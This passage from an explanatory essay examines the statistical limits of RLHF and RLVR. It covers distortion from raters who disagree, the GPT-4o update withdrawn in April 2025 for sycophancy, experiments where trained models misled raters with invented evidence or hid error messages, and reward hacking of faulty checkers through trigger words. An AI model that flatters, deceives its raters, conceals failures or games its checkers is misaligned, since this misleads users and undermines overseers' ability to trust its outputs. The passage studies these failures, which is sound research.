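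The method also needs a lot of data to certify rare harms. When all n past examples have equal weight, the worst-case term alone is B/(n + 1). If each harmful answer has a loss of 1 and the limit is one in a million, the developer needs about a million labelled answers from the safe policy, none of them harmful. The safe policy must also meet the limit itself. Prinster and colleagues note that almost any policy can fill this role if the limit is loose, but for a limit of one in a million, showing with 95% confidence that a policy qualifies takes three million trials without a harmful answer.

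## Unlimited comparisons from people who disagree

The crowdworkers who labelled answers for Safe RLHF agreed with one another on only about two thirds of their labels. Some of that disagreement is carelessness, which more labels will average out, but people also want different things. A nurse and a worried parent may ask the same question about a drug dose, and the answer that suits one may be useless to the other. The earlier intervals for raters of unequal reliability assume that everyone's choices reflect the same reward, so they don't account for this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much a policy can lose when raters differ in this way, even if the developer has unlimited comparisons.

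### How averaging loses strength of preference

In their model, every user has a value u(x) between 0 and 1 for each answer x, and chooses between answers by a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y)))

The constant β sets how sharply choices respond to value. RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward to them, as if they all came from a single "mythical user".

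A small example, adapted from one of the paper's proofs, has two answers and two groups of users, with β = 5.

| Group | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 81% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| All users | 100% | 0.19 | 0.081 | 49.5% |

A is worth 2.3 times as much as B on average, but B wins 50.5% of the comparisons. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, and without a KL penalty the trained policy always gives B.

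This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing A only four times as far from 50%. If the chance rose linearly with the difference in value, averaging the choices would give the same ranking as averaging the values, and A would win.

As in the flattery example, more data only makes the wrong choice more certain. None of the raters is careless or misled, so all of the error is specification error.

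### What no method can recover

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a method as

(best achievable average value) / (average value of the policy obtained)

in the worst case over all populations, as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. They prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

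To prove this, they adjust the two groups until A wins exactly half its comparisons, and replace B with a large number of equally good answers. Every comparison is then a fair coin flip. The data would look the same if any other answer were the valuable one, so no method can do better than a random guess, which will nearly always be wrong.

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 0 to one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
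|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 |

More consistent raters reduce estimation error, but they can increase the error that remains with unlimited comparisons, because inconsistent choices reveal how much raters care. If everyone in the example always chose their favourite answer, B would win 81% of the comparisons, and the data would not show that the majority has only a weak preference.

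A developer could overcome the limit by asking each person the same question many times. Users in the minority would choose A 99 times in 100, while users in the majority would choose B only 62 times in 100. These rates would reveal the two groups and the strength of their preferences. But people who see the same pair twice will probably repeat their first choice.

### Nash learning from human feedback

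Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. It uses the rate at which each answer beats each other answer, rather than reducing the comparisons to one score per answer. It treats training as a game between two policies, each of which must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference model. The result is an equilibrium policy, which no other permitted policy beats more than half the time.

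The proof that this works well takes only a few lines. For every user and every pair of answers,

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))) − ½ ≤ β · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

The right side is linear in the values, so the inequality also holds when averaged over users. Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the permitted policy with the highest average value. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero on average. The best policy's average value is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. This ratio equals the limit in the table, so no method can offer a better worst-case guarantee from one comparison per user.

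In the two-answer example, Nash learning also picks B, because B wins most comparisons. Nash learning's advantage over RLHF appears with three answers. Call them C, D and E, and suppose β is still 5.

| Group | Share of users | Value of C | Value of D | Value of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.5% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Minority | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All users | 100% | 0.975 | 0.195 | 0.025 |

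D beats C in 3.0% of comparisons, and E beats C in 3.1%. If the dataset almost always compares D and E with C rather than with each other, RLHF gives E a slightly higher reward than D. Suppose also that the reference model produces D and E about half the time each, and C so rarely that the KL limit stops the policy from moving to it. A limit of about 0.7 still lets the policy move entirely to E, so RLHF chooses E, although D is worth almost eight times as much. Nash learning compares D with E directly and chooses D, which wins 71% of the time.

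Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from RLHF in examples like this can grow exponentially with β. The loss has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, fits the same formula to votes from people with very different tasks. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, though they don't show that this has happened.

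*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the reference model gives. If B is the largest logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in these two sources, the distortion of RLHF with capped rewards grows roughly as β · B in a representative range of penalty strengths. Without a mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A lay summary of the paper describes the resulting model as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". This is more optimistic than the theorem, since even the best possible guarantee allows a loss by a factor of 2.5 at β = 5.

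A developer who compares answers from the model being trained can thus avoid the worst of these losses without switching to Nash learning. Buying more comparisons of the old kind would not have helped. These are theoretical worst-case results, so they don't show how much real chatbots lose. But the analysis identified a fault that no confidence interval around the fitted reward would have revealed, and it led to two practical ways of reducing that fault.

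### When the Bradley–Terry formula visibly fails

Preference data can show that a single Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the three-answer example. Under that model, the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two answers' scores, so for any three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. A rate of 80% would violate the model, even though all three preferences would still rank A above B and B above C. In the three-answer example, the log-odds of E over C, C over D and D over E are −3.43, 3.47 and 0.91, which add up to 0.95 instead of zero.

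Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, square this sum and average it over random triples of answers. They call the result the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when some Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. They then bound how much worse a trained policy's implied scores predict people's choices than an ideal predictor would:

excess prediction loss ≤ (error from a limited network) + (triangle-curl)/24 + (error from limited data)

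A larger network can make the first term arbitrarily small, and more data shrinks the third, but the middle term depends only on the preferences. The researchers also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl for cases where no preference is close to certain and the scores have fixed limits, so training can't remove this part of the loss.

The theorem separates specification error from estimation error unusually cleanly, but it applies only to predicting choices. Wills and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction doesn't guarantee better answers, because a policy can raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's while making both less likely. They don't give a practical way to estimate the triangle-curl from data, and leave that to future work.

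Even a perfect estimate would not reveal the fault in the first example. When every comparison is a fair coin flip, all the log-odds are zero and so is the triangle-curl. A Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, but the developer still can't tell which answer is worth most.

### The same loss when raters agree

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that comparisons can mislead even if all raters want the same thing. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and fine-tuning as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. A model can't recognise every prompt individually, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. Different strategies may be best for different prompts in that group, so choosing one is like choosing a winner when voters disagree.

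Suppose a model can answer maths questions directly or check its work first. On 80% of the questions both strategies give the right answer, and the direct answer is worth 1 while the checked answer, which is longer, is worth 0.9. On the other 20% the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the checked answer is worth 0.9. The direct strategy wins 80% of the comparisons but is worth 0.8 on average, against 0.9 for checking. A model that can't distinguish the hard questions from the easy ones will learn to answer directly, even though checking is better on average.

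Zhao and colleagues prove that with m strategies, the best achievable average value can exceed what any training method obtains by a factor of order √m, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Noise in the labels could reveal strength of preference, as it does for Gölz and colleagues, but only if the developer knows how noise and strength are related. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance of preferring an answer is proportional to its value, the possible loss is a factor of order m.

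They also looked for this bias in a small experiment. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they chose two correct answers from a model, only one of which backtracked to reconsider earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model standing in for a human rater, picked the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Each choice is defensible because both answers were correct, but a model trained on many such choices would learn not to check its work.

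Zhao and colleagues think the problem mainly affects reasoning and may not make RLHF less effective for safety training. Their argument is itself a reason for some caution about that, because a careful strategy that is slightly annoying on 999 prompts and prevents a disaster on one loses 99.9% of the comparisons. Developers can offset this by collecting separate safety labels on dangerous prompts, as Safe RLHF did, if they know which prompts are dangerous.

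### A few ratings can outweigh unlimited comparisons

Asking raters how much better one answer is than the other removes much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues that keeps distortion below a constant by adding graded judgements to rankings. The number of graded judgements needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Raters could provide them by flagging especially poor answers or saying how strongly they prefer one answer.

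In the two-answer example, no number of ordinary comparisons would lead to A. But if a random sample of users honestly rated both answers from 0 to 1, about 140 users would be enough to put A ahead of B by three standard errors. If each rating also had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would take about 280 users.

Averaging many ratings reduces random errors but doesn't correct exaggeration. If the majority rate B at 0.3 when it is worth 0.1 to them, B's average rises to 0.24 and it wins again. Casper and colleagues' warning that people calibrate numerical ratings poorly applies here, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design and calibrate such ratings. Graded feedback replaces one source of specification error with another, though a developer can test for the new error on answers whose value is already known.

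### Average satisfaction and severe harm

A method with a distortion of 1 would still not be safe. Suppose one answer is worth 0.9 to 99% of users and 0 to the rest, while another is worth 0.85 to everyone. The first has the higher average, 0.891, so the method would choose it. That choice is reasonable if the other 1% are only disappointed, but not if they follow the advice and die.

One could stretch the scale so that 0 stands for death and ordinary differences between answers are about a ten-thousandth of the range. If people choose the better of two answers that differ by this much 73% of the time, β must be about 10,000, and no method can guarantee a distortion below 5,000. A policy with a distortion of 5,000 could still give the deadly answer almost every time.

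Average value also counts only people in the population the developer samples. Someone who asks for help building a weapon may be fully satisfied by a working design, and the people it would injure don't take part in the comparison. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a varied population. It may not even be necessary for preventing severe harm, since a model that refused every request would satisfy hardly anyone but would give no one a weapon design. A developer who wants to prevent such harm needs a separate limit on dangerous answers, and needs to audit that limit without relying on whether users were satisfied.

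## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattery in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating ChatGPT's default version of GPT-4o, and by the following Monday it was withdrawing the update. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed what users believed or felt even when this conflicted with the facts or sound judgement. Users who tried it before launch had liked it.

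OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short notice of the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the launch decision. Neither post gives the test results as numbers, so readers can't redo the company's analysis and can only ask what a better one could have found.

### What changed in the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

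Changes that are harmless on their own can easily do this together. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and each of two new signals adds 0.2 to the flattering answer's score. The plain answer still leads by 0.1 if only one new signal is added, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 if both are. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and τ is 0.1, the trained policy gives the flattering answer 5% of the time with neither new signal, 27% with one and 73% with both.

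Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a simpler diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's posts do not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so both diagnoses rest on the company's own judgement.

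### Why it shipped

Before a launch, OpenAI tests a model offline on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the update's results generally looked good. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winner among a handful of candidates was a version called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

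OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy.

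OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers.

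### What a tighter interval would have done

Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 70% of the old version's rated answers and 71% of the new version's. With 10,000 ratings of each, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, so a cautious analyst might delay the launch. With a million ratings of each, the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.1 points, which removes the only statistical reason for delay.

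A more sophisticated analysis would also have corrected for picking the winner from several candidates. The winner's measured lead in an A/B test is usually due in small part to luck, so it overstates the true lead. Correcting for this would shrink HH's estimated lead, but HH would still come out ahead if users really did prefer it. Choosing the most popular of several candidates is also a weak form of best-of-n selection. It selected for user approval a second time, after training had already done so, which is why the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal.

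A separate measure of flattery could have been much smaller. Suppose OpenAI had written 400 prompts in which a user makes a false claim or proposes a bad plan, and found that the old version endorsed 20% of them and the new one 35%. That difference is almost five standard errors. Even the staff's impressions could have become usable evidence. If ten testers compare the two versions without knowing which is which, and nine pick the new one as more flattering, the probability that at least nine would pick it by chance is about 1%. OpenAI would have needed to give the testers a specific question and decide in advance that the answer could stop the launch.

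### Whether choosing the measure is also statistics

Statisticians can again reply that their work includes deciding what to measure, following people for longer, and looking at subgroups. A painkiller trial that recorded only whether patients liked the pill would not pass review, however many patients it had.

 The three suggestions differ in how much they would have helped, and the least obviously statistical one, choosing the measure, would have helped most.

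OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also won on daily return, already a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, and people may come back for years to a chatbot that flatters them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but the finding makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit.

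The case for testing subgroups is stronger. In a sample of conversations analysed after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If an update harmed all of them and each gave a thumbs-down, average approval would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. An A/B test needs about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that 0.07% rate. To detect a rise of one tenth, it needs about 2.4 million in each group, or roughly half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. Few organisations could run such a test, but OpenAI could, and here sample size and power calculations would matter for safety. The company would first have needed a way to recognise distress in conversations, which it was not yet looking for that spring. Such a test also exposes people to the harm it is meant to detect, so it suits small updates better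 than dangerous ones.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

The GPT-4o episode had no control group that could isolate the cause. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on tasks with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test in the benchmark.

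The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and once with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

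| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that raters tried. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, correctness rose and raters accepted far fewer additional mistakes, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself.

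These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage. The policy received only its beginning, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. With full passages, a newer language model and revised prompts, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

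Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that raters would no longer be misled. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strongly it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but the original paper doesn't mention it, and its percentages are a poor guide to what a well-run training process would do.

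The dispute helps answer whether statistical rigor matters for safety, whichever side is right. Wen and colleagues tested whether raters' errors increased and obtained p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Those tests could not detect that the reward models had never been given the passages. The critics fixed this by giving the models more text as input.

### When raters see only part of what happened

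Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such raters with unlimited comparisons. A rater who sees only part of an episode forms a belief about the rest, and chooses between episodes by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their expected values under that belief. If what the rater sees depends only on what happened, the fitted reward for an episode s becomes, up to a constant,

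r*(s) = average of u over the episodes the rater thinks possible after seeing the visible part of s

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The values below are invented. The rater sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Fitted reward |
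|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Installation fails, error shown | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Empty log | −7 | −0.7 |
| Assistant does not try | Empty log | 0 | −0.7 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that shows its errors is worth 2.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 1.5. The fitted reward scores them at 2.5 and 4.65 respectively, so training favours hiding errors. Showing errors would score higher only if the rater thought concealment was more than 71% likely.

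Suspicious raters can also reward the wrong behavior. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a rater who suspects that the assistant did nothing will reward it for printing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best one does not look best, the policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that it looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. Overjustification means that it sacrifices real value to stop raters underestimating it. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

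A statistician could try to correct the inference by modelling what raters believe about the parts they don't see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, this produced the best policy three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing each rater's beliefs. Small mistakes about those beliefs do limited damage when the comparisons otherwise identify the true values, but sometimes they don't. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much people would mind that.

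Someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up is in a similar position, because they have read the advice but haven't yet seen the result of following it.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, connect biased preferences to the behaviour of the trained policy. Take a prompt containing a false claim, and let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r̂/τ) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Then training changes the probability of agreement by

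p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Under light optimisation pressure, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few extreme scores can determine the result. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every correcting answer scores 1. Agreeing answers usually score 0.5, but one in a hundred scores 3. Under light pressure (τ = 1), training reduces agreement to 40%. Under strong pressure (τ = 0.2), it raises agreement to 99.5%. A developer who checked for sycophancy early in training, while the pressure was still light, would have concluded that the reward discouraged it.

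The researchers also trace the bias in the reward to the people who supply the comparisons. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the chatbot example at the start, a penalty of 0.41 would bring the policy's rate of flattery from 98% back to the original 50%. Training on the true value would have taken it well below that, so the penalty prevents amplification but does not supply the missing information about what benefits users. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

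*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey theory that favours answers which turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The rule was designed to encourage honest answers where nobody can check them. In April 2025, however, users seem to have sincerely liked GPT-4o's flattering responses, so dishonesty was probably not the problem.

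### Later versions of ChatGPT

Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the restored version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a pattern that lasted through spring and summer. The cases alone don't establish how far any version caused the crises.

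GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. These evaluations measure the response to distress, which bears more directly on safety than the rate of flattery does. They don't show whether preference data had stopped rewarding agreement. Reviewing the wider literature in early 2026, Shapira and colleagues wrote that sycophancy can persist even in frontier systems and tends to increase with model size.

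Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Commercial pressure had worked both for and against HH, since customers' ratings and daily visits had favored releasing it and their complaints then got it withdrawn within days.

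## Rewards checked by programs

In the GPT-4o episode, users rewarded what they liked. For some tasks, a developer can replace users' opinions with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and usually assigns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Flattery doesn't raise an answer's score on a test suite, but test suites have other faults.

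### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a reward model

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On maths and code, simple rules rewarded R1 for correct final answers and for keeping to the required format. DeepSeek wrote that it avoided neural reward models on these tasks because they may be open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, as Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. Trained with rule-based rewards alone, an early version called R1-Zero raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to over 70%.

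Nobody can write such rules for helpfulness or harmlessness, so DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests in R1's last stage. According to the version of the paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them might lead to reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning was then a small part of the cost of training. DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning its base model into R1 at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of what it reported for the base model. By December 2025, its spending on post-training for V3.2 was more than a tenth of the pretraining cost. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, with over ten times the computing power it had used before. These are the companies' own figures, and not all of this training uses program-checked rewards. But *LLMs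 Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) already calls RLVR the dominant way of improving models' reasoning, so errors in the checkers now affect a large share of what frontier models learn.

### Rare successes and imperfect checkers

A preference dataset is a fixed and expensive sample, often of another model's answers. A checker costs little to run and scores whatever the current policy writes, so the developer can get millions of fresh labels on the answers that training produces. This reduces the problems of small samples and thin coverage, which caused most of the estimation error in the earlier theorems. The remaining error is mainly specification error in the checker. There is also a new difficulty, because a model seldom solves a hard problem at all.

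R1's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 answers. There is an 85% chance that all 16 fail, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one answer passes, its advantage is 3.9, while the other 15 get −0.26 each. A single pass on a hard problem thus has a large effect, including when the checker was wrong to grant it.

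A checker can accept more wrong answers than correct ones when the model rarely solves the problem. For example, if 1% of the model's answers are correct, a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones will accept 10.7% of all answers, and 93% of those will be wrong.

Error rates of this size are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements from 58 studies. Rule-based maths checkers hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, often because of notation or formatting. Test suites for code tend instead to accept incorrect code. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an attacker allowed several attempts found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement,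 which may not express the intended problem.

Gupta and Joshi still think it is sound to choose rules for their resistance to hacking, because accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a correct one.

### Correcting random errors

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel. Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let R be the reward the checker gives. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, whatever else the answer contains. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀, so

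average of R = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · c

Solving for c gives a corrected reward that equals c on average:

corrected reward = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ₀) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ₁). The denominator is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward then matches the true reward: 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one.

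*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average, because a policy can't make all its answers more likely at once. Uncorrected random errors therefore leave the average direction of learning unchanged and only shrink each step to 70% of its proper size. The correction matters more with a KL penalty, because the weakened reward makes the penalty relatively heavier. A penalty of τ = 0.1 then acts like one of 0.14, and the policy settles closer to the reference model however long it trains.

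GRPO would also cancel a naive version of the correction, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. This gives the same advantages whether passes and failures count as 1 and 0 or as 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this step and train directly on the corrected values.

Gupta and Joshi's other version needs only the false-reject rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer then gets zero on average and a wrong one −0.7, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers. The developer can estimate ρ₁ with ordinary survey sampling, by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. Suppose the first checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the second finds that 15 of 40 sampled rejections were correct. Then about 150 of the 400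 rejected answers were correct. If all 600 accepted answers were also correct, the estimate of ρ₁ is 150/750, or 20%. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected training.

All of this assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on what the answer says. Suppose instead that the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 10% of wrong answers at the start, and rejects all others. The measured false-accept rate is still 10%.

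| Answer | Chance of passing | Average reward, uncorrected | Average reward, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, in a way that always passes | 100% | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Wrong in any other way | 0% | 0.00 | −0.14 |

The wrong answer that always passes earns 1.29 every time, more than a correct one. If the reference model gives correct answers 20% of the time and this kind of wrong answer 8% of the time, a policy trained with τ = 0.1 gives the wrong answer 75% of the time without the correction and 87% with it. The correction restores the reward to full strength, which does harm when the reward favours the wrong answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and in that case they treat ρ₀ and ρ₁ as average rates that leave some bias uncorrected.

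### When a model can learn to trigger the error

Egashira and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a checker's errors matters. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the exact answer, and deliberately introduced faults into the checker. The table shows how these faults affected the models' true performance. The percentages, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, are the shares of sums that a 7-billion-parameter model got right by the end of training, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker.

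| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower, with later recovery |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | Stops improving at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain programming term | Collapses to 0.6% |

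The checker that rejected English marked nearly every correct answer wrong at the start, but this only delayed learning. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The two trigger words had very different effects because they accompanied different habits. The polite word appeared alongside ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, which training left mostly intact. The programming term appeared alongside writing code and inventing its output, so rewarding it taught the model to stop calculating.

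The researchers measure this with conditional advantage, which is how much the true quality of answers containing the trigger differs from the average. Common triggers caused collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers associated with bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

An average error rate can't distinguish these cases, and it can even rank checkers in the wrong order. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final results because training pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. A developer choosing between them by initial error rate would have picked the worse checker, however precise the estimate.

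### Whether noisy checkers are tolerable

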